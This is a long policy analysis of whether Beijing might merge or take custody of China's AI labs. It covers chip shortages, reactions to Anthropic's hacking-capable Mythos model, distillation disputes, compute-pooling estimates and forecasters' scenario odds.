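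According to Reuters, Huawei coordinates this effort across a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, runs the wider chip strategy. He also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the party body best placed to run a merged AI programme. If Reuters' sources are right, he already has experience of a project that secretly pools private and state engineers to pursue a single goal.

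This is the closest known example of consolidation in Chinese civilian technology today, though the account relies on a few anonymous sources. Even here the state has worked through a company, Huawei, which says its employees own it and runs a large commercial business alongside its state work. The rest of the chip industry also remains divided. SMIC has domestic competitors, and Huawei's AI chips compete with those of Cambricon and several other Chinese designers.

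### Why Beijing centralised lithography and not AI

The Chinese state had to organise the work on an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine because no Chinese company would have built one alone. The machine needs light sources, mirrors and precision mechanics from institutes with little reason to work together, and it will earn nothing for years. Chinese chip factories would much rather have bought ASML's machines. In AI, by contrast, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have each trained models close to the American frontier on their own, and customers and investors pay for much of the work.

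The Shenzhen team also has a clear target, as the nuclear programme did. It is trying to reproduce an existing machine and will have succeeded when its copy prints good chips at a reasonable cost, whereas there is no such test for AGI.

A third reason is that merging the labs would only reallocate the chips already in China, whereas a working lithography machine could end the shortage. Leaders with limited time and political capital would sensibly start with the factories. But a machine that starts making chips in 2028 or 2030 would not help a lab that needs them in 2027. If leaders came to believe that the next two years would decide the AI race, pooling the labs' chips would look much more attractive.

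The shortage has also never been complete, because labs have rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and trained their own models on the answers of American ones. The November rule targets the rentals, and Beijing has so far responded only with statements. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

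Two days later, Trump and Xi held hands in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, though the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Beijing seems to be treating the rule as something to bargain over. The rule's effect on the labs will not be clear until data centres have had to apply for licences, so three weeks of calm are weak evidence of how Beijing would handle a real loss of foreign computing.

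### Chinese reactions to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its ability to find software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own systems first. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early Chinese reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect, with few commentators loudly doubting Anthropic's account of the model.

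Some Chinese analysts thought the arrangement itself was dangerous. China-based staff of the consultancy IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as Western ones. They expected the gap in defensive technology to widen, because members of Project Glasswing would learn of flaws early and repair them, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves.

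This disadvantage is real but smaller than it sounds for open-source software, because developers publish their fixes for everyone. In October 2026 researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, and Chinese companies could install them as soon as anyone else. Five days later SC Media UK had reports of attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but none of mass attacks. The flaws alarmed website owners around the world but did not cause a disaster that Beijing had to respond to.

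Several events in June made Mythos look more like a weapon. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models could transform hacking within months. Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) reported that Mythos had, in some circumstances, got into some of the US National Security Agency's most secure networks. Press reports also said that the agency was itself using the model. Together, these reports must have alarmed Chinese officials, who remember what Snowden revealed about the agency.

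Also in June, the US government temporarily banned foreigners from using Mythos 5. The ban made little practical difference in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, but it showed that Washington would treat a private company's model as a strategic asset.

The first public calls for a Chinese answer to Mythos came from the security industry. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said that China could not leave it in American hands alone. Zhou, who sells security products, would gain from a national effort to build an equivalent. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes security companies and leading state universities building AI agents and training specialists to counter such models. If that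 is accurate, the early response to Mythos was spread across many institutions, as the response to Snowden had been.

### What officials did about Mythos

In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon against China, and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed the report and added that, in one assessment, the model wrote working attacks on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. Officials were drafting responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. China might sanction American AI firms or put them on a list of restricted entities.

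信報財經新聞's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, citing the same Bloomberg story, reports that Beijing had no plans for immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer. Anthropic has no business in China, so a penalty would have been mostly symbolic. But Beijing does sometimes carry out such threats. In June it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of firms with military links.

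All of these options targeted American companies, and none would have changed who runs China's labs. An official who thinks the danger comes from Anthropic has little reason to distrust Zhipu or Moonshot and more reason to want them to succeed.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September article for the internet regulator's journal. He presented them as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatened China's critical infrastructure, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen put political security first among his six main risks, warning that hostile groups could use AI to spread rumours, harmful information and confrontation cheaply. He seems to worry at least as much about AI-generated content reaching Chinese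 citizens as about hacking. That worry leads to content rules and registration, which China already has.

The day after Chen's article, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, non-binding guidance that treats loss of control over AI as a core risk. In his article, Chen criticised American "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an international public good, which fits poorly with wanting to restrict access to China's best models. But he was writing for publication, and China presents itself to other countries as a supporter of openness.

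The state does some of its hacking work outside the labs. Recorded Future News, which employs Martin, reported earlier in 2026 on leaked documents that appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them. If the platform exists, Chinese security agencies can use AI for hacking without owning DeepSeek. They would still want a strong general model to build on, and they can download several.

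### Kimi K3

In July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model at the time. Reuters had reported that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to such models. K3 would have been the obvious model to hold back if fear of Mythos had made the leadership want custody of Chinese frontier models.

A contributor to ChinaTalk wrote that Moonshot had released K3 "without any fuss", and that Zhipu had similarly released GLM 5.2 after Mythos appeared. The contributor added that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and would probably seek quiet approval before publishing anything alarming. Outsiders can therefore tell that officials allowed K3's release, but not whether they examined the model first.

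K3 was also an imperfect test. ChinaTalk's writers thought it brought China close to a model on a par with Mythos but not all the way there, and they still expected the real decision to come with a later release. Officials who allowed K3's release might decide differently about a model with Mythos's capabilities. In June a vice-minister of the planning commission had paraphrased Xi as wanting stronger prevention of AI risks and cooperation on supervising AI, which at least suggests that officials were thinking about the question.

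Bessent responded to Moonshot's publication of K3 by raising the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen American intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures". This put Beijing in the position of defending a private lab against a foreign government.

### The distillation dispute

The quarrel over K3 was part of a longer dispute about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic published its own accusations against seven labs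 two days later.

Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that, during talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The truth probably lies between these accounts, since the official had a reason to emphasize theft and people close to the labs had a reason to emphasize Chinese skill.

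How a future shock would work depends partly on how much Chinese labs rely on the outputs of American models. If they rely on them heavily, American companies can hurt them by keeping their best models private. In an April piece translated by ChinaTalk, the Chinese technology outlet Founder Park warned that labs behind the frontier would lose the chance to distil the best models and would find it increasingly hard even to learn how those models solve problems. Mythos was the first example, since the public could not use it at launch.

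A loss of that kind would resemble the chip controls, in that China would have to replace a foreign supply with its own work. Officials might then see a case for making the labs share research that they now duplicate. There is no sign of this yet. The Chinese inquiry that followed Anthropic's report concerned customers' data going abroad. Washington accused the labs together, which may have made Beijing trust them more, because officials now share an opponent with the companies they supervise. Sanctions on a lab would strengthen that effect. They would also leave the lab with fewer foreign customers and make it more dependent on Chinese state contracts.

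### Talks with Washington

Diplomacy has been Beijing's most visible response to fear of American AI. Limits on dangerous uses of AI came up when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and by August Chinese officials wanted a "win-win" tone for further discussions. On 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

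The two governments' statements matched almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a television interview in November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. His interview is weaker evidence than a joint text. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" in the interview and said that attackers were using them.

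The incident channel could make a takeover of the labs slightly less likely. If a model caused a blackout in Shanghai, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, a criminal had acted alone or a Chinese system had failed. They would be most likely to take emergency measures if they blamed the United States. A working channel would let Washington deny involvement and perhaps share evidence, though Beijing might not believe it.

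Talks also commit a government to little, and it can prepare while it talks. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. The dialogue is good evidence that Beijing took Mythos seriously, but we can infer little from it about what Beijing has decided to do with its own models.

### How a larger shock might differ

Taylor's view that foreign threats bring money for innovation fits Beijing's response to the chip controls well. It fits the response to Mythos less well, since the proposals that followed were mostly restrictions. Zhang's pattern of alarm and retreat fits that response better. In July officials were discussing whether to keep the best models in China, and by October they had drafted a rule that would let foreigners continue using them online. If that was a retreat, it came before any harsh measure had taken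 effect.

Both shocks also gave China's leaders plenty of time to respond. Washington tightened the chip controls in steps, and each step left the labs some other way to get computing power. Mythos frightened officials but is not publicly known to have harmed anything in China. After the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, by contrast, leaders had to respond to deaths within days.

An attack on Chinese infrastructure that Beijing blamed on an American model would resemble 1999 much more closely. Leaders would immediately want the best Chinese models for defence, and might set up a project to build a Chinese Mythos. The project would have one foreign product to match, a test that officials could understand and the state as its main customer, the same features that led to central control of lithography. It would need some of the labs' engineers and a large share of the available chips,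 and the government might well choose a single company to lead it, as it chose Huawei for lithography.

A sudden loss of chips would put more pressure on all the labs at once. Data centres in Southeast Asia could stop serving Chinese customers after February 2027 if Washington refuses the licences, and Washington could ban the H200 again. The labs would then have to share the foreign chips already in the country and whatever Huawei and its Chinese competitors could make. Beijing could first try the easier remedy of letting its companies buy the H200s that it now discourages them from buying. Lifting those limits would be a sign that the shortage had begun to worry the leadership. Consolidation would become much more plausible if H200s were no longer for sale.

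Outsiders might be slow to notice a new programme. When Reuters reported on the lithography project, it said the wider drive had lasted about six years and the team had finished the prototype months earlier. Only eight months have passed since Anthropic announced Mythos, so the lack of reports about a state project to build a Chinese equivalent is weak evidence that none exists.

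## Whether state control would speed up or slow down Chinese AI

Merging the labs would probably give China a one-off gain of several months, because a single programme could train on chips now divided among rival labs. The drawbacks would take longer to appear, as good researchers left or lost interest and no competitor remained to expose bad decisions. A state programme that ran alongside the labs would start with fewer chips but would avoid most of those drawbacks.

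### What pooling the chips would add

Suppose the best Chinese lab holds 30 percent of the country's usable AI chips. Pooling them all would give it 3.3 times as much compute. If the compute behind the world's largest training runs grows 4.5 times a year, the lab would otherwise need about ten months to reach that level (the logarithm of 3.3 divided by the logarithm of 4.5 gives 0.8 years). *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth at five times a year, which cuts the gain to nine months. Chinese labs are short of chips, so their training compute may be growing more slowly. At three times a year, the same pool would save them 13 months. The gain comes only once, and afterwards the programme could grow only as fast as China made or bought more chips.

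ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centres abroad, where Beijing could not commandeer them and where the American rule of November 2026 may cut off Chinese customers. Of the roughly 1.8 million in China, half are Chinese-made, and the rest are split about evenly between legal imports and smuggled chips.

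ByteDance probably holds the most chips, and 30 percent is a fair guess for its share. City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* reports that the company planned to spend about $23 billion on AI in 2026. That is about a third of the $70 billion that Goldman Sachs forecast all Chinese internet firms would invest in data centres that year, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. But a year's spending is only a rough guide to how many chips a company holds, and ByteDance needs many of its chips to recommend videos.

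Smaller labs have far less compute. According to a leaked transcript examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026), DeepSeek's founder told investors in July that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Huawei AI chips in China. Pooling the country's chips would give a lab that has 5 percent of them 20 times as much compute, a gain worth almost two years. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to the American frontier with small shares, so their success cannot depend on chips alone.

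The next table starts from the lab with 30 of every 100 chips and assumes that it trains on half of them and serves users with the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the same split for OpenAI in 2025.

| Illustrative case | Chips used for training, out of 100 | Gain over the best lab | Time saved at five times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best lab alone | 15 | None | None |
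| All chips pooled, half still serve users | 50 | 3.3 times | 9 months |
| All chips pooled, none serve users | 100 | 6.7 times | 14 months |
| Half serve users, and only a third of rivals' training chips match the lab's | 27 | 1.8 times | 4 months |
| The same, and distance between sites costs a fifth of the speed | 21 | 1.4 times | Under 3 months |

Serving users does not reduce the gain if every lab does it to the same extent. Cutting users off would add five months to the gain, but it would be disruptive. China's models now process 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, up from 100 billion in early 2024 (Fortune China (2026)). Leaders might accept that disruption in a war, but probably not over a trade dispute.

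The one-third in the table roughly matches what Chinese labs own. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled Nvidia chips and the H800, a chip that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023, make up just under a third of the compute inside the country. Huawei's Ascend chips make up nearly 40 percent, and the rest is older or weaker Nvidia chips and chips from a dozen other companies. Chips from different makers use different software, networks and number formats, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on chips from several makers. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that FlagOS, a software system from a Beijing research academy, connects 35 types of chip. FlagOS makes it quicker to move a model from one chip to another, which is easier than training a model on all of them at once.

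Distance causes a similar difficulty. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates, and one slow machine holds up the others. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that late updates can also make a run fail altogether. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while the largest known American site holds 1.5 million. According to Introl, China's network for spreading AI work over long distances appears to work, but spreading many separate jobs is much easier than splitting one. The loss of a fifth in the table is a guess, and the real loss could be much larger.

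The lower rows of the table are too pessimistic in one respect. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model. Experiments, tests and fine-tuning account for the rest, and a programme could run many of these on whatever chips it had. He also estimates that Nvidia's best system performs eight to ten times as well as a Huawei Ascend chip in training, but only three to five times as well in answering users. A central allocator would therefore train on Nvidia chips and serve users with Huawei's. DeepSeek and Moonshot already seem to split the work this way on a small scale.

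Even if China pooled all its compute perfectly, it would not be ahead. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk counts inside China. It had quadrupled its compute that year and planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026. Pooling also isn't necessary to build a model like Kimi K3. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, used for most of a year, could support a programme of that size, which is within a large company's reach. The case for a merger therefore depends on wanting a training run much bigger than any Chinese lab has tried.

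The market already pools some compute. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes start-ups renting it from the cloud businesses of Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials could extend this by paying for one very large cluster and renting it to whichever lab had the best proposal.

China might gain more by using its idle chips. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* bases its estimate on the work that Chinese AI does and also arrives at 2.8 million chips, but only by assuming that about 20 percent of them are busy at any moment. If that is right, putting half of them to work would add more than most rows of the table. The 20 percent is an informed guess, though, and at 30 percent the estimate would fall to 1.9 million chips.

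### Researchers, rivalry and delay

Several employers now compete for China's best AI researchers, and some offer millions. A merger would end that competition and threaten the value of any shares the researchers hold, which can be large at a company like Moonshot, valued at $35 billion in its mid-2026 funding round. The travel limits already make it hard to emigrate, so unhappy researchers would be more likely to move to a university, start a company in another field or stay and do only what they were told. Officials would find it hard to detect this last response, because hours and training runs are easier to measure than the quality of ideas.

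Recruitment would suffer too. Many leading AI researchers in American labs are Chinese, and they would have little reason to come home for a secret programme whose staff needed permission to travel. But a real emergency might inspire people, as it did some of the scientists who built China's atomic bomb. There is little direct evidence on how AI researchers would react, and it would probably depend on whether they thought the threat was genuine.

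Rivalry helps because labs that are short of chips try different ways of saving them. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The food-delivery company Meituan designed its LongCat model around the limits of Chinese chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says that his team made its M4 model 55 times as efficient in two months. This is the company's own figure from a product launch, and it covers a redesign of everything from the model's architecture to the hardware, but even a small part of that gain would match the 3.3 times from pooling. A merged programme would probably back only one or two designs, and it would take longer to discover a bad choice.

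Competition also wastes effort because labs repeat one another's failed experiments. In 2025 Beijing started a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody gains. Lin argues that this kind of market pays too little for long-term basic research. A merger could remove some of the duplication, but so would a shared library of failed experiments, if the labs could be persuaded to report theirs honestly.

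Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so a merger that took nine months to organise would use up the whole gain in the simple case. Suppose instead that it took three months and that the programme then progressed a quarter more slowly than the labs would have. It would start six months ahead, lose three months a year and fall behind after two years. If it were only a tenth slower, its lead would last five years. Nobody knows which slowdown is closer to the truth, and the size of the slowdown matters more than the exact size of the pool.

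The labs would also lose contact with users and developers abroad. Foreign programmers test Chinese open-weight models, adapt them and report their faults, and Lin writes that roughly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. Chinese researchers could still read foreign papers from inside a secret programme, so the labs would mostly lose feedback, income and reputation. These matter less to a government that wants a military model than to one that wants to sell AI to the world.

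### State ownership, subsidies and innovation

Economists have mostly studied subsidies and ownership, which are milder than a takeover. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) compared the subsidies that firms listed on Chinese stock markets received between 2007 and 2018 with the firms' productivity before and afterwards. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies for research or new equipment did no better, though subsidised firms employed slightly more people. The study is largely descriptive by its own account, so some of these firms may already have been in decline.

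| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Branstetter and colleagues | Listed firms, 2007 to 2018 | Subsidies go to less productive firms, and slower productivity growth follows |
| Howell | Subsidised firms matched with similar unsubsidised ones | More innovation in high-tech industries, worse economic performance |
| Görg | Firms in clusters with subsidised neighbours | Unsubsidised firms' productivity usually grows more slowly |
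| Harris and Li | Firms in 26 industries, 1998 to 2007 | Moderate help raises productivity, heavy help does less |
| Fang and colleagues | State firms before and after privatisation, compared with other firms | Innovation rises after privatisation |

Howell's (2017) result in *Picking 'winners' in China* might suit Beijing best, because worse economic performance is acceptable if the aim is a capable model and not a profitable company. The economist Holger Görg and his co-authors found that the harm to unsubsidised neighbours tended to outweigh the other effects, which suggests that favouring one lab could hurt the others as they compete for what is left. Harris and Li's *Government Assistance and Total Factor Productivity* is the most encouraging about state help, up to a point.

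*Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and Wu, 2016) comes closest to testing the effect of ownership itself, though it studied firms the state sold rather than firms it took over. Innovation rose after the sales, and it rose more in cities that protected patents better. But officials may have sold the more promising firms, and taking a firm over need not reverse the effect of selling it. None of these results can be converted into months gained or lost by an AI lab, since most of the firms were ordinary manufacturers and none was part of a crash programme. They do make it unlikely that state money alone would improve the labs.

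The chip funds have had both failures and successes. The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin, or HSMC, a start-up that collapsed without making a chip. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but the local officials who funded it could not judge its expertise. They were impressed that it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, and bought an advanced ASML lithography machine. Soon after the machine arrived, the company pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The company failed to pay its contractors, and construction stopped.

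The memory-chip maker CXMT is the opposite case. The city of Hefei backed it from its start in 2016 and kept funding it through years of losses. When CXMT listed in July 2026, its shares rose almost 500 percent on the first day, and investors valued it at roughly 500 billion yuan.

Merging DeepSeek and Qwen would avoid HSMC's mistake, since both have already built good models. A new state institute would be more likely to repeat it, because officials would have to choose its leaders before it had produced anything.

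### After the platform crackdown

The crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 is the best recent test of how Chinese founders and investors react when the state is alarmed. Regulators halted Ant's $37 billion share sale, then fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. They banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in July 2021 and approved no new video games for about eight months. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The founders of ByteDance, Pinduoduo and the video app Kuaishou stepped down as chief executive, and in 2022 Alibaba and Tencent cut thousands of jobs.

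It is hard to say how much of this the crackdown caused. Covid lockdowns, a property slump and rising American interest rates hit the same companies at the same time. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support the platform companies, and a large fine on Ant in July 2023 more or less ended the campaign. Fortune China credits the AI boom with getting the big companies out of years of regulatory trouble.

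AI start-ups kept appearing. MiniMax began in late 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, and Moonshot and DeepSeek followed in 2023 as it ended. This suggests that engineers and investors recover quickly once officials relax. But regulators targeted payments, lending, tutoring and games, and left research teams intact. A takeover would affect researchers directly and be much harder to undo, because a dissolved team does not re-form when the policy changes. On the other hand, a merger would come with money and prestige, whereas the crackdown was mostly punishment.

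### What the state could offer

**Secrecy.** A state programme could protect its models better than companies can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. The paper is about an American project, but Chinese labs would face the same problem if they stopped publishing their weights. However, the state could guard the labs' servers without merging the labs. Secrecy would also stop Chinese labs from learning from one another's published methods, and this learning is one reason so many of them are near the frontier.

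China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A state that did not need a profit could fund decade-long research, as Hefei did for CXMT. At present, though, investors are eager to fund the best labs, and Yan, who gave M4 50 out of 100, blames its weaknesses on a shortage of computing power rather than money. State funding would matter much more if a crisis scared private investors away.

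China's advantage in electricity generation lets it run many weak chips, while American companies would struggle to power fewer strong ones. The extra power makes up for some of the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but it doesn't reduce the time chips spend waiting for one another. The labs can also use the same power stations without a merger.

Guaranteed chips would help a single lab a great deal, but the state can't guarantee more chips than the country has. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese executives expect to spend 46 percent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30 percent, according to a Bloomberg survey that Fortune (2026) reported in July. If they do, more of the country's chips will come under officials' influence,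 but each chip will be less useful for training.

### A merger, or a programme beside the labs

These arguments mostly concern a merger, in which DeepSeek, Qwen and the others would give up their own research. Beijing could instead build a separate programme and leave the labs alone. That would preserve competition between the labs and most of the researchers' goodwill. Leaders could also judge the programme against the labs, and would know something was wrong if DeepSeek's public model beat the state's secret one.

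Such a programme could use new chips instead of taking existing ones. Chi and Xu report official figures that put China's AI computing power in September 2026 at 146 percent above a year earlier, which means more than half of it was less than a year old. A programme that received every new chip for a year could end up with more than half the country's compute while the labs kept all they had. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China sends its new chips to one vast site during 2026, but there is no sign that this happened. Even a quarter of the new chips would give the programme about 15 percent of the country's compute, half the share that the best lab holds in the illustration above.

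The labs would still be held back, because they would have to train next year's models on this year's chips. Progress would slow at MiniMax and Moonshot well before the state programme produced results. The Cairo Review's point about takeovers also applies to a new programme. A lab that answers mainly to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to compute.

China already has a small version of state-run AI development. China Telecom, which the state owns, trained its Xing4.1-Preview model entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips and livestreamed the training for three days in late November. The food-delivery company Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic chips for LongCat, about six times as many, though they were probably weaker. This gap suggests that the state's own programme is not the favoured route to the frontier.

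Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that a party-state can mobilise resources for a single spectacular success, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, but cannot sustain the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution needs. Their Chinese example, DeepSeek, is a strange choice because a hedge fund paid for it and the state had put in nothing. The distinction is still useful. A programme with one defined product, such as a model that finds flaws in foreign software, could succeed before the drawbacks of central control built up. Staying at the frontier year after year is harder and depends more on rivalry between the labs.

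## Scenarios and forecasts

Hardly anyone has published a probability that China will merge its AI labs. The closest estimates, from four colleagues at a newsletter and a few online forecasting questions, range from 9 to 45 percent, but most are for a milder step than a merger or for an outcome that was never defined. *AI 2027*, the most detailed scenario of a merger, includes no probability for it.

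### Three outcomes for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026 ChinaTalk published three short stories about what Beijing would do once a Chinese lab had a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Each follows a fictional Zhipu model called GLM 6. In the open-release story, Zhipu publishes the weights and officials have to cope with the consequences. In the staged-access story, ministries and big state companies get the model first, trusted firms such as Huawei and Alibaba get it about two months later, and most other Chinese companies get it a few months after that. In the secret-model story, the state keeps the full model and Zhipu releases a weakened one.

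Four staff members then gave their odds, in percent. Two of them appear by first name only.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Aqib | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Lily | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene Zhang | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Average | 32.5 | 45 | 22.5 |

Without Irene Zhang, the average for the secret model would be 15 percent.

Schneider expects China to tighten control over frontier AI. He does not predict a lockdown, because he doubts that Xi trusts the state to keep up with the frontier by itself. He argues that giving away a powerful model brings China goodwill abroad and hurts American AI companies, but that those benefits are spread thinly. The harm falls on the security services, which do not want separatists and foreign spies to have the same hacking tools. He also thinks Xi likes "assassin's maces", weapons that an enemy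 does not expect, and would not give one away for good publicity. He discounts Xi's July speech on openness because it reminds him of Xi's 2017 speech at Davos. Xi presented himself there as a counterweight to American tariffs, and China went on to put economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia.

Aqib gives more weight to what officials have done so far. Zhipu and Moonshot both published strong models after Mythos appeared, and nobody visibly stopped them. He would consider open release even more likely if Reuters had not reported that regulators were discussing limits. Lily thinks the private labs have done so well that the party may doubt the state could add anything. She also thinks many officials want ordinary developers to have the best tools available.

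Irene Zhang expects Beijing to settle most questions about frontier models in private, and thinks outsiders would probably never learn of a secret model. She bases this on the history of secret weapons programmes and on officials' recent emphasis on preventing AI risks. The disagreement is largely about whether officials will treat a Chinese equivalent of Mythos like recent AI releases or like a weapon.

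Some of the gap may also arise because Schneider and Irene Zhang define the secret outcome differently. Schneider describes it as nationalisation and an indefinite lockdown. Zhang has in mind a much smaller step, in which a regulator partly absorbs Zhipu and hides one system, so each could be right about their own version.

### How much control the secret model would involve

In the secret-model story, the internet regulator changes its registration rules in September 2026. Companies must report every major update, assess its hacking risks and give the government exclusive access. The Ministry of State Security and the army's cyber force test Zhipu's GLM 6. Two days after receiving the model, the regulator summons the company's leaders and makes a deal. Ministries and the military run the full model on their own machines. China then uses it against weaker countries, and hacks Paraguay's citizen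 records to frighten the government there into dropping its recognition of Taiwan.

This scenario is custody with partial consolidation. Zhipu gains computing power and researchers from its rivals, and the regulator stops the rivals from publishing their model weights. But Zhipu keeps its shareholders and consumer business, and the other labs continue training their own models, only more slowly. In a full merger, the other labs would stop training their own models. None of the four writers gave odds for a full merger. If it counts as an extreme form of the secret outcome, their average odds for it would have to be below 22.5 percent, and probably well below.

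Staged access is also a form of custody, because officials decide who may use the model and when. Adding its probability to that of the secret model gives an average of 67.5 percent for some form of custody. Even in the open-release scenario, officials end up licensing later models. None of the four writers expects control to stay at its current level, and they disagree mostly about how far it will go.

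The three outcomes do not cover every case. Zhipu could sell GLM 6 through an app and keep the weights private for commercial reasons, without a state order. Schneider thinks the labs are heading that way because, unlike Nvidia, they have no chip business that profits when models are free. One outcome can also follow another. Aqib points out that Chinese state companies have notoriously poor security and might be the first victims of an openly released model, after which the government could crack down on the whole industry. Odds for the first month after a release are a poor guide to the situation two years later. Schneider has the two-year period in mind, and the others give no period.

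This choice will not arise until a Chinese lab builds such a model. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks large-scale risks, gave an average date of 15 December 2026 for an open-source model with Mythos's abilities, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73 percent chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable, defined as scoring 160 or more on ECI, an index of general ability. A model could reach that score without being exceptionally good at hacking, so it might not alarm officials in Beijing.

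Two of the scenarios included steps with dates that have now passed. In reality, the regulator's September document was a non-binding framework, and the commerce ministry's October draft concerned exports. Neither gives the government exclusive access to anything.

### A merger beside a nuclear power station

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best lab, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. China's General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. Hawks in the party convince him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalise AI research.

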